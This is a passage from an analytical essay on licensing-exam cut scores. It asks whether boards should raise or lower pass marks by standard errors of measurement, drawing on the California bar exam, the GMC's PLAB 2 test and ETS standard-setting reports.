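Only 1.8 percent of examinees would have reached the panels' passing mark on the written part. Chad Buckendahl, the psychometrician advising the State Bar, instead recommended marks based largely on pass rates in earlier years. The Committee of Bar Examiners then subtracted two SEMs from his recommendation because of the disruption. The State Bar submitted the proposal on April 29 and the court agreed on May 2, according to the State Bar of California's *State Bar announces February 2025 bar exam results* (2025). The pass rate was 56 percent, and later grading changes raised it to 63 percent, according to *California Bar Exam Score Changes Push 230 Takers Over Passing Line* (2025).

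The 26-point reduction is larger than two SEMs of the total score. The committee subtracted two SEMs from each part (6 points and 20 points), but errors on separate parts partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the SEM of the total is √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4 points, so the reduction is about 2.5 SEMs.

The SEM also doesn't measure the harm from a disruption. It describes errors that raise some scores and lower others, while a frozen screen or lost working time mostly lowers them. An appropriate correction would equal the number of points candidates lost to the disruption, which two SEMs does not estimate. The average score on the written part was 423, about ten points higher than in the previous two Februaries. This gives no sign of a large loss, although the questions may have been easier and some candidates may still have lost many points.

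Lowering the pass mark for everyone also helped people who had no technical problems. After the July 2021 examination, the State Bar had instead corrected individual scores. It used each affected person's results from undisrupted sessions to estimate what they would have scored on the disrupted questions, and raised any score that fell below the estimate. In 2025, Buckendahl concluded that the data were not reliable enough to sort people by how badly the problems had affected them, so the committee lowered the pass mark for everyone, for that examination only.

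## Why have licensing bodies raised the cut to protect the public?

Several examining bodies in British medicine raise the cut instead of lowering it. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors in the UK, and many doctors who qualified abroad join its register by passing the Professional and Linguistic Assessments Board (PLAB) test. The test has a written part followed by a clinical part, PLAB 2, in which candidates perform a short task at each of a series of stations, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. The GMC adds one SEM to the PLAB 2 pass mark. An independently led working group that reviewed the test for the GMC in 2014 called this "imperative for patient safety".

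### The argument from public protection

The argument for raising the cut is that a licence exists to protect the public, so candidates should have to show competence by a margin larger than the test's typical error. The GMC's main legal objective is to protect and promote the public's health and safety, and patients rely on its register because they cannot test a doctor themselves. Candidates sit the examination knowing that they may fail, but patients do not knowingly accept the risk that their doctor passed by luck. A false pass is also harder to correct than a false fail, because a candidate who fails can usually resit, while one who passes never has to.

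The argument for raising the cut reverses the burden of proof in the benefit-of-the-doubt argument. The board assumes that the candidate is not competent, and the candidate has to show otherwise. Neither argument establishes how much proof is enough, so the argument for raising the cut gives no reason to prefer a rise of one SEM to a rise of two.

The argument about consent is strongest for emergency patients, who take whichever doctor is on duty. It is weaker in occupations where clients can compare practitioners and risk losing only money. A board that followed this reasoning would use a larger margin in more dangerous occupations, but the SEM depends only on the test.

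A false pass can be caught later, but only after the doctor has joined the register. The GMC's reviewers noted that employers must check for themselves that a doctor is suitable for a particular post, and must not treat a PLAB pass as proof. The GMC can also discipline doctors, but this often happens after a patient has suffered harm.

The reviewers did not propose adding an SEM to the cut score for the written part, which had a reliability of at least 0.9, compared with about 0.65 for the clinical part, PLAB 2. A person who wrongly passes the written part still has to pass the clinical one, which may justify treating the two parts differently. The reviewers accepted that adding an SEM for PLAB 2 might seem unfair to borderline candidates, but they thought it a reasonable compromise between the risk to patients and the consequences of a "slightly raised number of false negatives", meaning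 candidates who wrongly fail.

### How many competent doctors fail

The increase in false fails was probably more than slight. *Report of Analyses of PLAB Part 2 to the General Medical Council* (Swanson, 2018) gives the pass rates, reliability and SEM for the format the reviewers were assessing and for its 2016 replacement. On a percentage scale, the SEM was 4.85 points for the old format and 4.03 for the new one. The next table uses Swanson's figures to estimate the effect of adding one SEM. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that the borderline mark is the right standard, and that only the total score decides who passes.

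| PLAB 2 format | Pass rate without and with the SEM | False passes per 1,000 candidates, without and with | False fails per 1,000 candidates, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (2011–2016) | 86% and 68% | 25 and 6 | 82 and 248 |
| New (2016–2017) | 91% and 80% | 17 and 4 | 45 and 139 |

On these assumptions, adding the SEM to the cut score triples the number of competent doctors who fail. It adds almost 9 false fails for each false pass it prevents in the old format, and about 7 in the new one. The last fraction of a point is worth adding only if a false pass is at least about 19 times as bad as a false fail in the old format, or 17 times in the new one.

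Such a ratio may be reasonable for doctors, because an incompetent doctor can injure many patients over a career, while a competent one who fails may lose only the time until the next sitting. However, the reviewers did not state a ratio, and their reasoning left out the harm a false fail does to patients, who lose a competent doctor at least for a while. Since the GMC's objective includes promoting health as well as protecting it, an unfilled post on a hospital ward is a reason against a high pass mark.

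Critics of licensing also suspect the motive for raising a cut, because licensed practitioners gain from having fewer competitors. The GMC's working group gave patient safety as its reason, and its members included a representative of patients and the public and a doctor who had taken the PLAB test. Practitioners' gain doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but when a board raises the cut without saying how much worse it considers a false pass than a false fail, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being cautious or limiting competition.

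Retakes are another reason to raise the cut, because they give candidates more chances of a lucky score. A borderline candidate has an 87.5 percent chance of passing within three independent attempts at the original cut, but only about a 40 percent chance if the cut is one SEM higher. The GMC's reviewers worried that candidates might also pass because they had become familiar with the material. They recommended a limit of four attempts at each part, citing moderately strong evidence that performance levels off after the fourth. In the new format's first year, according to Swanson, the pass rate was 81.6 percent at the first attempt, 75.3 percent at the second and 69.2 percent at the third. Among the 53 candidates who had already failed at least three times, it was still 56.6 percent. Unlike a higher cut, a limit on attempts reduces lucky passes without failing more competent people at their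 first sitting.

### Which British examinations add an SEM

The GMC still uses the rule for PLAB 2. According to its *Understanding your results*, the overall pass mark is one SEM above the sum of the stations' cut scores, which come from borderline regression. Candidates must also pass a minimum number of stations, so that very good work at a few cannot make up for failing most of the others.

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) applies the same rule to the total score in its two clinical examinations, which have 16 stations and 160 marks. It sets the membership examination at the level of a doctor's first day as a registrar (a senior trainee) and the fellowship examination at the level of the first day as a consultant. Candidates are already doctors, so a pass shows that they are ready for a more senior role.

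The rules for setting the cut vary among British medical schools. The Medical Licensing Assessment is meant to show that everyone who joins the register meets a common threshold, but each school runs its own clinical examination, which the GMC checks against a list of requirements. In 2019, GMC staff discussed draft requirements with 36 schools and the team that runs PLAB 2. The GMC's *Thematic report on the Clinical and Professional Skills Assessment formative meetings* states that some of these examining bodies added one SEM to the cut. Those that tested students in two stages added two SEMs at the first stage to decide who had to take the second. A few subtracted one SEM, but only at individual stations.

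The draft requirement on standard setting asked each body to show how and why it set its standards, but did not tell it to add or subtract anything. The GMC then decides on each school separately. In its *Medical Licensing Assessment (MLA)* (2024), for example, the GMC found that the University of Cambridge's clinical examination met the requirements. According to the 2019 accounts, doctors trained abroad always had to clear an extra SEM, while British graduates had to do so only at some schools. Public protection does not justify this difference, because a false pass in either group puts patients at equal risk.

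When a body adds an SEM, its pass mark also depends on how its statisticians calculate reliability. Trainee general practitioners in the UK take the Simulated Consultation Assessment, which consists of 12 consultations with actors. An examiner gives three scores for each consultation, and the Royal College of General Practitioners treats the 36 scores as separate pieces of evidence when it calculates reliability. Pulse's *MRCGP assessment pass mark too low, academics tell GMC* reported in November 2025 that a group of psychometricians had objected to this method because three scores from the same consultation are not independent. If a case happens to suit a candidate, all three scores may go up together, and the formula counts this agreement as consistency. The calculated reliability is then too high and the SEM too low.

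The complainants estimated that, as a result, the pass mark was two to three marks too low and more than 150 extra candidates passed each year. The college replied that its method was robust and evidence-based, and the GMC said it was looking into the complaint. Swanson had raised a related problem with PLAB 2. He thought the SEM was too small because the formula the GMC used to calculate it separately for each day left out some of the error due to differences between stations and examiners.

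### Homer's study of 349 sittings

In a clinical examination, examiners affect the cut as well as the scores, because borderline regression uses the marks and grades they award. An examiner who gives low marks but ordinary grades lowers the cut, since the fitted line then predicts a lower mark for a borderline performance. If several such examiners work on the same day, the pass mark may be too low. In *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency*, Homer (2020) measured this effect in PLAB 2 and checked whether the added SEM was large enough to cover it.

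Homer used 6,214 station cut scores from 349 sittings over the 34 months to July 2019. Each sitting had up to 18 stations and 36 candidates, and the same examiner stayed at a station all day. Between them, the sittings used 547 examiners and 330 different stations. Because examiners worked at different stations on different days, Homer could separate the effect of the examiner from the effect of the station. He used a mixed model, which splits each cut score into several parts and estimates how much each part varies:

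station cut score = overall average + examiner effect + station effect + sitting effect + remainder

Examiners accounted for 56 percent of the variance in station cut scores, stations for 6 percent and sittings for less than 1 percent. The model left the other 37 percent unexplained. Stations were marked out of 12, and the average cut was about 5.6. The examiner effects had an SD of about 0.6 marks, so examiners one SD below and above the average would produce cuts of about 5.0 and 6.2.

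Much of this variation cancels out over a whole sitting. With 18 examiners, the SD of their average effect is 0.6/√18, or about 0.14 marks per station, which is 1.2 percentage points. Homer calculated a "fair" cut for each sitting, the cut that examiners of average stringency would have produced at the same stations. The fair cut averaged 47.25 percent, compared with 46.31 percent for the actual cut before the GMC added the SEM. The SEM averaged 3.6 percentage points.

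In 96 percent of the 349 sittings, the actual cut plus one SEM was at least as high as the fair cut. In the other 13, the fair cut was more than one SEM above the actual cut. Homer's abstract says that the fair cut was within one SEM of the actual cut, which would also rule out a fair cut more than one SEM below. This hardly changes the figure. The fair cut was higher than the actual cut by an average of 0.94 points, with an SD of 1.61 points, so if the differences follow a bell curve, only about one sitting would have had a fair cut more than one SEM below the actual one.

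Homer concludes that the SEM generally protects the public from almost all the false passes caused by examiners' cuts that are too low. In his figures, the final pass mark was rarely below the fair cut. But the GMC added the SEM at every sitting, including those where the examiners' cut was already too high. If the differences between the examiners' cut and the fair one follow a bell curve, the examiners' cut was too high in about 28 percent of sittings, and adding the SEM moved the cut further from the fair one in about 70 percent.

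The GMC could correct the cut for examiners by replacing the actual cut with the fair cut. Homer considers this less troubling than changing individual candidates' scores, but expects it to make little difference in most sittings if the GMC still adds the SEM. If the GMC only wanted to correct for examiners, it could use the fair cut without adding the 3.6 points.

The fair cut is also fair only relative to other examiners, so if examiners as a group are too lenient, it will be too low. Homer had no data on individual candidates, so he could not count the false passes the SEM prevented or the false fails it caused. He also did not measure how the doctors later treated patients. A final pass mark above the fair cut does not show that the margin is a good one, since a pass mark of 90 percent would also have been above the fair cut in every sitting.

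### A second upward adjustment

The GMC now raises the PLAB 2 cut. The pass rate had risen from 67.7 percent in the old format to 79.9 percent in the new one, and Swanson thought the change to borderline regression was the most likely cause. He suggested making unqualified candidates less likely to pass by adding more SEMs to the cut, using a larger estimate of the SEM, or requiring candidates to pass more stations.

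The GMC still adds one SEM, but it also sets each station's cut slightly above the borderline grade. Examiners grade candidates from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 3 (good), with borderline at 1. According to Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, the GMC now uses the mark the line predicts for a grade of 1.2. The external examiners Cope and Cullen, in *PLAB External Examiner Report 2025*, report that marks rise by about two for each grade, so the extra 0.2 adds about 0.4 marks per station. If stations still carry 12 marks, this raises the cut by about 3.3 percentage points, almost as much as the average SEM in the earlier study. Together, the two adjustments would put the pass mark nearly two SEMs above borderline.

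Swanson wanted a higher cut to reverse a rise in the pass rate that nobody had fully explained, which is a different reason from measurement error. The new cut could have been too low, but the old one could also have been too high, or the candidates could have improved. A board can't use the SEM to determine which of these is true, or how far to move the cut in response.

The GMC has relaxed another part of the standard. It used to require candidates to pass 10 of the 16 stations, but since January 2024 the number has depended on how difficult the stations are, and is usually 9 or 10. Homer found that 63.7 percent of 32,234 candidates passed between January 2024 and November 2025, and that 59.0 percent would have passed under the old rule.

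### Evidence from later practice

The research the GMC commissioned for its 2014 review looked at what happened to doctors after they passed. Those who did better at their first attempt at each part were less likely to be censured later over their fitness to practise, even after the researchers controlled for age and gender. Doctors who took PLAB 2 three or more times were far more likely to be censured than those who passed at the first attempt.

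PLAB results therefore give some indication of how doctors will later practise, which supports having a demanding examination, but the findings do not show how demanding it should be. The extra SEM directly affects candidates who score between the original cut and the raised one. They cannot join the register through PLAB unless they pass at a later attempt, so the GMC cannot observe how they would have practised if it had let them through the first time. It could, however, compare doctors who passed by less than one SEM with those who passed comfortably. If the first group had no more complaints or censures than the second, the case for the extra margin would be weaker.

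## Does measurement error justify moving the cut at all?

Few psychometricians dispute that a board may change a panel's recommendation. *Policy Makers in Standard Setting* (2020), a set of slides from the company Alpine Testing, collects statements to this effect. Geisinger and McCormick (2010) write that decision makers have a responsibility and a right to look beyond the panel's recommendation. Zieky, Perie and Livingston (2008) call the final choice a policy decision and say that policymakers must consider its likely consequences and accept responsibility for it.

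The dispute is about the reason for the change. Psychometricians have several objections to basing it on measurement error, and each has a reply.

### Error runs in both directions

Rudner points out that any test that is not perfectly reliable will misclassify some candidates on each side of the cut. In the hypothetical examination with a standard of 130 and an SEM of 6, a candidate with a true score of 127 has a 31 percent chance of wrongly passing, and a candidate with a true score of 133 has the same chance of wrongly failing. Measurement error is therefore as much a reason to raise the cut as to lower it, so a board needs some other reason for choosing a direction, such as a belief that one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

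Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, accept that policymakers may adjust a cut to make students less likely to fail, or to pass, because of random fluctuation. They want policymakers to choose the direction of the adjustment by asking whether it is better to pass a student who deserves to fail or to fail one who deserves to pass. ETS's *Score Requirements and Classification Decisions* applies the same reasoning to English tests, where a false pass puts a student in a class that is too hard and a false fail in one that is too easy.

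The case for a shift still depends on measurement error. On a perfectly reliable test, nobody would wrongly pass or fail at the panel's cut, so moving the cut could only turn correct decisions into wrong ones, however harmful a false pass might be.

The objection also doesn't account for the candidate group. Measurement error can justify a small shift even when the two mistakes are equally bad. In the example, the best cut is then about 128.5 instead of 130, and it would be 125 if the reliability were 0.75. The shift is always away from the group's average score, so it is downward for a strong group and upward for a weak one. Neither protecting the public nor giving candidates the benefit of the doubt is a reason for this shift.

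### The SEM does not measure harm

If the licensing examinations for anaesthetists and interior designers have the same spread of scores and the same reliability, they have the same SEM. Two boards that each add one SEM to the cut score will therefore demand the same margin, even though incompetence is more dangerous in an anaesthetist, who can kill a patient.

This objection follows from the formula for the SEM, but it does not make the SEM irrelevant. If true scores and errors follow bell curves, the shift that does the least harm is

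best shift = z × SEM/√reliability − (average score − standard) × (1 − reliability)/reliability

A positive result means raising the cut. z depends only on how bad a false pass is compared with a false fail. If a false pass is r times as bad, z is the point on the standard normal curve with r/(1 + r) of the area to its left. So z is 0 when the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.43 when a false pass is twice as bad, and 1.34 when it is ten times as bad.

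For a given reliability, the first part of the formula is proportional to the SEM, so the SEM is a sensible unit for a margin. But the number of SEMs has to come from a judgment about harm and will rarely be a whole number. A z of 1 implies that a false pass is about 5.3 times as bad as a false fail, and a z of 2 implies that it is about 43 times as bad. A board has no particular reason to choose either ratio over 3 or 10.

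The second part of the formula corrects for the candidate group. Always adding one SEM omits this correction, so the same rule implies different cost ratios for different groups.

### Less reliable tests get larger shifts

Suppose two examinations have the same standard of 130, the same average score of 145 and the same SD of 20, but one has a reliability of 0.91 and the other 0.75. Their SEMs are 6 and 10 points. A board that adds one SEM to each gets these results:

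| Reliability | Raised cut | Pass rate before and after | Competent candidates who fail, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 136 | 77% and 67% | 5% and 15% |
| 0.75 | 140 | 77% and 60% | 10% and 27% |

A candidate with a true score of 136 is well above the standard. After the cut is raised by an SEM, this candidate has an even chance of passing the more reliable test but only about a one-in-three chance of passing the other. A testing body could reduce the reliability from 0.91 to 0.75 by dropping about 70 percent of the questions, according to the usual formula relating test length to reliability. This would save the body money but cause competent candidates to fail more often. If the board subtracted an SEM instead, the less reliable test would put the public at greater risk, because its cut would fall to 120, compared with 124 on the other test.

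*Psychometrics for physicians* (Tavakol and O'Brien, 2022) advises doctors who set examinations not to use a high SEM to adjust a pass mark, because a high SEM suggests that the scores contain a lot of noise. A board that followed this advice would adjust the pass mark only when the test was fairly precise, and then only by a small amount. In contrast, the reviewers of the PLAB test supported adding an SEM only to the pass mark for the clinical part, the less reliable of the test's two parts.

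In the reviewers' defence, a less reliable test produces more false passes, so a board worried about them has reason to want a larger margin. The formula for the best shift partly supports this. If a false pass is 7.5 times as bad as a false fail, the best rise is about 6 points on the more reliable test and 8.7 on the less reliable one. Raising the cut on the less reliable test by a full SEM of 10 points is therefore too much, but only by about 1.3 points.

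However, a less reliable test does not always call for a larger rise in the cut. If a false pass is only 1.5 times as bad as a false fail, the board should leave the cut almost unchanged on the more reliable test. It should lower the cut by about 2 points on the less reliable one, because there the correction for the candidate group lowers the cut more than the concern about false passes raises it.

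### The board may count the same concern twice

Panelists may consider the harm from mistakes before the board does. According to Fabrey and colleagues, one thing panelists learn to consider when they rate a question is the risk of a practitioner lacking the knowledge it tests. Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, recommends discussing the consequences of false passes and false fails during the panel's training. If the panelists then recommend a high cut because the work is dangerous, and the board adds an SEM for the same reason, the danger raises the cut twice.

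For example, suppose a just-competent candidate would score 127, but the panelists have unsafe practice in mind and recommend 130. The board takes 130 as the just-competent score and adds one SEM of 6 points, which sets the cut at 136. That is 9 points, or 1.5 SEMs, above 127. The board expects a just-competent candidate to pass 16 percent of the time, but the true figure is about 7 percent.

A board can also be lenient twice. In Richard Jaeger's method, several groups of panelists recommend cuts, and the lowest group median becomes the cut. Cizek notes that choosing the lowest median tacitly assumes something about how serious the two mistakes are relative to each other. If the board then subtracts an SEM to protect candidates, it gives them a second concession for the same reason.

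Retakes raise a similar problem. According to the Virginia Department of Education's *Standard Error of Measurement*, the state allows for the SEM on its school tests by letting students retake them. A student who fails by bad luck gets another chance, so also lowering the cut would compensate for the same bad luck twice. Pass rates can also influence the cut twice. Fabrey and colleagues report that panelists sometimes see the expected pass rate before making their final ratings, and the board may look at the same figure when deciding whether to adjust the panel's result.

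The board can avoid counting the same harms twice by finding out what the panel took into account. If the panelists only estimated what a borderline candidate would score, nobody has yet weighed the harms, and the board has to do so. Fabrey and colleagues cite accreditation standards under which the report on a standard-setting study may cover the risk of passing unqualified candidates and failing qualified ones. In Malawi, the panel that recommended the original mark for health workers also lowered it, so its members at least knew which concerns they had already considered. Double counting is a serious objection when a separate board knows only the number the panel recommended.

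### What a pass means after the shift

A cut score is supposed to represent a level of performance. *Validating the Performance Standards Associated With Passing Scores* (Kane, 1994) divides this claim into two assumptions. The descriptive assumption is that the cut corresponds to the performance standard, so that candidates who score above it are likely to meet the standard and those who score below it are not. The policy assumption is that the standard is reasonable for the purpose of the decision.

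If the board raises the cut by an SEM without changing the description of the just-competent practitioner, it weakens the descriptive assumption. In the example with a reliability of 0.91, 18 percent of the candidates who fail at the panel's cut of 130 are competent. Raising the cut by one SEM increases that share to 36 percent, and raising it by two increases it to 51 percent. A candidate who fails is then slightly more likely than not to meet the standard, which is the opposite of what the descriptive assumption requires.

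Gregory Stone makes a related argument in *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions* (2011), a published reply to a question from Anthony James. He thinks a board should judge a change to the cut by the content it adds or removes, not by a calculation. In his view, a board should ask what knowledge it would no longer require before it lowers the cut, and go ahead only if it can accept the loss. Stone also rejects the idea of a false pass or false fail. If the standard is a defined set of content, he argues, people may disagree with the standard, but the process has not produced a false result.

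Stone's advice is harder to follow when candidates with the same score know different things, as they often do. Kane (The Bar Examiner, 2002) points out that one candidate may be strong in one activity and weak in another, while a second candidate has the opposite pattern. Lowering the cut by four points lets candidates miss four more questions, which may differ from one candidate to the next. Stone's dismissal of false results also does not account for luck on the day. Even if everyone agrees on the content, a candidate who has mastered it can still score below the cut.

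Boards can reply to Kane's objection by distinguishing the standard from the evidence they require. The standard is a true score of 130, and the cut of 136 is the observed score at which the board is confident enough that a candidate has reached it. On this view, the performance description has not changed, and a pass is stronger evidence that a candidate meets it, because the share of passing candidates who are below the standard falls from 4 percent to 1 percent. But a fail no longer supports the conclusion that the candidate is incompetent. The board can defend the higher cut as a demand for stronger evidence, provided it does not tell people who fail that they fell below the standard.

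A board may instead want practitioners to be better than the panel described. That concerns Kane's policy assumption, and the board can address it by changing the standard. Kane gives the example of firefighters, for whom researchers estimated a minimum aerobic capacity of 33.5 units. Because aerobic capacity declines with age, he says, it may be advisable to hire people who exceed the minimum by a substantial margin. The size of that margin would depend on how quickly fitness declines, which an employer can study but which the fitness test's SEM does not measure.

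In *Using Empirical Results to Validate Performance Standards* (2017), Kane gives boards some latitude by arguing for judging a cut by whether the decisions based on it are reasonable, broadly acceptable and mostly beneficial. However, he still expects the candidates assigned to a level to be able to do what its description claims. *A System of Performance Standards*, a paper on school testing, proposes planning for a policy review that considers consequences, and treats this review as part of the evidence for the cut. Such a review could support a shifted cut if the board examined the effects of the shift and didn't just describe its size as one SEM.

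### What the professional standards require

The main professional guidance on testing in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) produced it jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association. The 2014 edition is still current, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page, and the three bodies made it free to read in 2021.

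The *Standards* ask for an estimate of the SEM near each cut score used to classify candidates, so that users know how precise the scores are where decisions are in doubt. The 1985 edition had a similar guideline, which Cizek describes as secondary. The current requirement is only to report the error, and it does not tell a board to add the SEM to the cut score or subtract it.

Under another, more restrictive provision, the passing level on a credentialing test should depend on the knowledge and skills needed for acceptable work in the occupation, and should not be adjusted to control how many people pass. This rules out practices like Alabama's in the 1980s, when the state lowered its marks by three SEMs to reach a politically acceptable pass rate. It also counts against lowering a mark because teachers are scarce, although the South Carolina court thought a state could lawfully do so. The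 *Standards* are professional guidance, not law, so a board can disregard them but may then have to explain why.

The provision is hard to enforce because every change to the cut changes the number who pass. In The Bar Examiner, Kane calls the pass rate "an entirely predictable function of the passing score" once the distribution of scores is known. A board that says it is allowing for measurement error can therefore predict how many more people will pass. An outsider who sees only the new cut cannot tell whether the board chose it to allow for error or to change the pass rate.

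Pass rates can be legitimate evidence. If an examination failed everybody, the board would have good reason to suspect that the panel had misunderstood its task. Fabrey and colleagues observe that many programs go further and use pass rates as their main evidence for the cut, although the standard is supposed to be independent of how many people meet it. Investigating a surprising pass rate is different from choosing a cut to produce a desired one, but expressing the shift in SEMs can hide which of the two the board did.

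### Does a fixed rule restrain the board?

The best defence of the convention is that it limits the board's discretion, even though the SEM does not measure harm. No calculation yields a single correct cut, and boards are under pressure from schools that want their graduates to pass and practitioners who may want less competition. Margolis and colleagues trace the pressure from practitioners to medieval guilds, whose entry rules had more to do with controlling trade than with ensuring competence. A published rule that allows only small, conventional shifts might stop a board from choosing whatever pass rate it wants. Candidates would know the rule before they sat the examination, and the board would treat each year's candidates the same way.

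Psychometricians' views on arbitrary decisions lend this argument some support. Fabrey and colleagues accept that an adjustment may be arbitrary, in the sense of resting on judgment, but say it should not be capricious. Tavakol and O'Brien think an adjusted pass mark is likely to survive a legal challenge if the decision is unbiased and neither capricious nor erratic. A fixed rule could help a board meet those conditions even if the size of the shift was only a convention.

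Whether the convention restrains a board depends on who chooses the direction and the number of SEMs, and when. Tavakol and O'Brien describe shifts of one, two or three SEMs either way, which gives a board seven possible cuts, including the panel's. In the example with an average score of 145 and an SEM of 6, they produce these pass rates:

| Shift | Cut score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| −3 SEM | 112 | 95% |
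| −2 SEM | 118 | 91% |
| −1 SEM | 124 | 85% |
| None | 130 | 77% |
| +1 SEM | 136 | 67% |
| +2 SEM | 142 | 56% |
| +3 SEM | 148 | 44% |

Neighbouring pass rates are at most about 12 percentage points apart, so a board can get within about 6 points of any pass rate it wants between 44 and 95 percent and still describe the result as an allowance for measurement error. The restraint on the board is weakest when the test is least reliable. If the reliability is 0.75, shifts of up to two SEMs give pass rates from 40 to 96 percent, so the board doesn't need the third SEM.

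Tavakol and O'Brien's own example shows how this can happen. An examination has a calculated pass mark of 80 and an SEM of 4. If the test seems too difficult and too few students pass, the examiners could lower the mark by one SEM to 76, or by two to 72. The examiners calculate the SEM after the examination, when they can already see the results. They are reacting to the number of passes, and the SEM only sets the size of each step at four marks. Tavakol and O'Brien do ask examiners to consider patient safety, the consistency of the panel and the consequences of the change, but a board could weigh all of these without using the SEM.

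South Carolina subtracted one, two or three SEMs depending on the teaching field, and Alabama's contractor offered the state a choice of two or three after seeing how few people would pass. The convention of shifting by SEMs did not determine the number in either state. The GMC's rule for PLAB 2 is much closer to the ideal. The GMC adds exactly one SEM at every sitting and publishes this rule, so it cannot decide after a sitting to add two or none instead.

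A rule like the GMC's still leaves other ways to move the pass mark. The GMC also sets each station's cut slightly above the borderline grade, which raises the mark by almost as much as the SEM adjustment does. A body that always uses one SEM can still change the size of the shift by calculating reliability differently, as in the dispute over the general practitioners' examination. To remove this discretion, a board would have to fix the direction of the shift, the number of SEMs, the SEM formula and the method for setting the underlying cut before anyone saw the scores.

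Doing all this would restrain a board because the rule would be fixed in advance. A published commitment always to adopt the panel's cut would restrain it just as much. The board could also commit to treating a false pass as, say, four times as bad as a false fail, and calculate the cut from that ratio. That would be equally binding, and candidates and the public would also know what the board was trying to achieve.

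## Which error should set the size of the shift, the candidate's or the panel's?

A board that decides to move the cut score by "one standard error" must choose which standard error to use. The standard error of measurement (SEM) describes how much a candidate's score varies by chance, while the standard error of the cut score describes how much the cut varies depending on who sits on the panel.

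The choice can change the shift a lot. In the hypothetical examination with a recommended cut of 130, the SEM is 6 points. If that cut came from 15 panelists whose individual cuts had an SD of 9 points, the standard error of the cut is 2.3 points.

### Individual errors and a shared error

Each candidate has their own measurement error. Some are lucky and others unlucky, and in a large group the luck nearly cancels out. If the same 1,000 candidates sat many equivalent versions of the hypothetical examination, about 773 would pass on average, and the number would typically differ from that by only about 7. But different people would pass each time, so a competent candidate could still fail on a bad day.

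An error in the cut affects every candidate in the same direction. Suppose the average recommendation of many equivalent panels would be 127.7, but this panel recommended 130. The cut is then 2.3 points too high, and about 33 fewer candidates in 1,000 pass. A candidate with a true score of 127.7 should have an even chance of passing but has only a 35 percent chance.

Testing a larger group does not reduce the effect of error in the cut on the pass rate. Among 10,000 candidates, luck in the scores typically changes the number who pass by about 23, or 0.2 percent of the group. The error in the cut changes it by about 330, which is still 3.3 percent. Examiner stringency in PLAB 2 is also a shared error, since everyone at a sitting faces the same cut.

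The two errors need different remedies. A candidate who retakes the examination gets a new measurement error but faces the same cut. Adding questions reduces the SEM but does not make a strict panel less strict.

### How to calculate the panel's error

The usual formula is

standard error of the cut = SD of the panelists' cuts / √(number of panelists)

With 15 panelists and an SD of 9, the standard error is 9/√15, or 2.3 points. The SD measures how far apart the panelists are, and it stays about the same whatever the size of the panel. The standard error measures how far their average would typically move if other practitioners had sat on the panel. It shrinks as the panel grows, but slowly, and the board would need 60 panelists to halve it.

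In a review of the Angoff method, Ricker defines the standard error of the cut as the SD of the panelists' cuts, without the usual division by the square root of the number of panelists. A board that subtracts one standard error from 130 would get 121 under Ricker's definition and about 128 under the usual one.

The usual formula also assumes that the panelists are a random sample of practitioners and that they judge independently. Discussion violates the second assumption. In an extreme case, all 15 panelists might agree on 130 after discussion. The SD of their cuts would be zero, and so would the standard error, but another panel might have agreed on 125.

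### The two error figures in a Praxis report

Two panels that rated the same Praxis test show how this can happen. For ETS's *Multistate Standard-Setting Technical Report* (2021), 25 educators rated a test for mathematics teachers with 60 scored questions. The panels agreed on one description of the borderline candidate but otherwise worked separately. As in the 2024 exercise, panelists could change their ratings after discussion.

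| | Panel 1 (13 people) | Panel 2 (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut before discussion | 37.25 | 40.00 |
| Standard error before discussion | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Average cut after discussion | 37.18 | 39.94 |
| Standard error after discussion | 1.17 | 1.05 |

Discussion reduced the standard errors by a quarter in one panel and a third in the other, but the panels stayed almost 2.8 points apart. If the panels differed only because of who sat on them, the typical gap would be about 2.2 points based on the errors before discussion and about 1.6 based on those after. The actual gap fits the larger errors better, although one pair of panels is too few to be sure. ETS acknowledges that the published figure probably understates the uncertainty, because panelists are seldom a random sample and only their first ratings may be independent.

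ETS nevertheless uses the smaller figures to compare the panels. It notes that the ranges within two standard errors of each cut overlap, so the cuts may be comparable. This check is easy to pass, because the ranges overlap unless the cuts are more than 4.4 points apart.

More discussion does not always reduce the standard error. *Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments* describes a panel that set three cuts over three rounds by placing bookmarks in a list of questions ordered by difficulty. The standard errors of two cuts hardly changed between rounds, and the standard error of the third grew.

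ETS averaged the two mathematics panels' cuts and rounded the result up to 39. It gives state boards the panels' standard errors, 1.17 and 1.05, and the SEM at the cut, 3.73, which is more than three times either panel's error. It then lists the cuts one and two SEMs away from the recommendation (32, 36, 43 and 47) but none based on the panels' error.

As in its 2024 report, ETS asks each state to decide whether avoiding false passes or avoiding false fails matters more. That decision determines the direction of the shift, but ETS does not tell the state which standard error to use or how far to move the cut score.

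### Error from the choice of questions

The panelists' SD also leaves out mistakes that they all make about the same questions. Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019) studied this source of error in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*. Generalizability theory splits the variation in a set of ratings into parts, such as those due to panelists and those due to questions.

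Some of the variation between questions is harmless. Panelists should give a hard question a low estimate, and borderline candidates will seldom answer it correctly, so the cut and the candidates' scores fall together. But if panelists estimate that 80 percent of borderline candidates will answer a question correctly and only 60 percent do, the question makes the cut 0.2 points too high. A different set of questions would produce different misjudgments and therefore a different error in the cut.

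Clauser and colleagues estimated how much of the variation between questions is error of this kind, once using the panelists' probabilities and once after converting these to a scale of candidate ability. The results differed somewhat, but in both analyses leaving the questions out of the calculation was wrong.

Suppose the hypothetical examination has 200 one-point questions, and practitioners as a group misjudge each one by about 0.15 points, either too high or too low. If the misjudgments are unrelated, they add up to a typical error of 0.15 × √200, or 2.1 points. Combining this with the 2.3 points from the choice of panelists gives the cut a standard error of √(2.3² + 2.1²), or 3.1 points.

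Misjudgments in the same direction are worse because they do not cancel out. If panelists overestimate borderline candidates by 0.02 on every question, the cut is 4 points too high. They could agree perfectly and still make this mistake, so a standard error calculated from their disagreement does not include it.

### Four cuts for the Korean medical licensing examination

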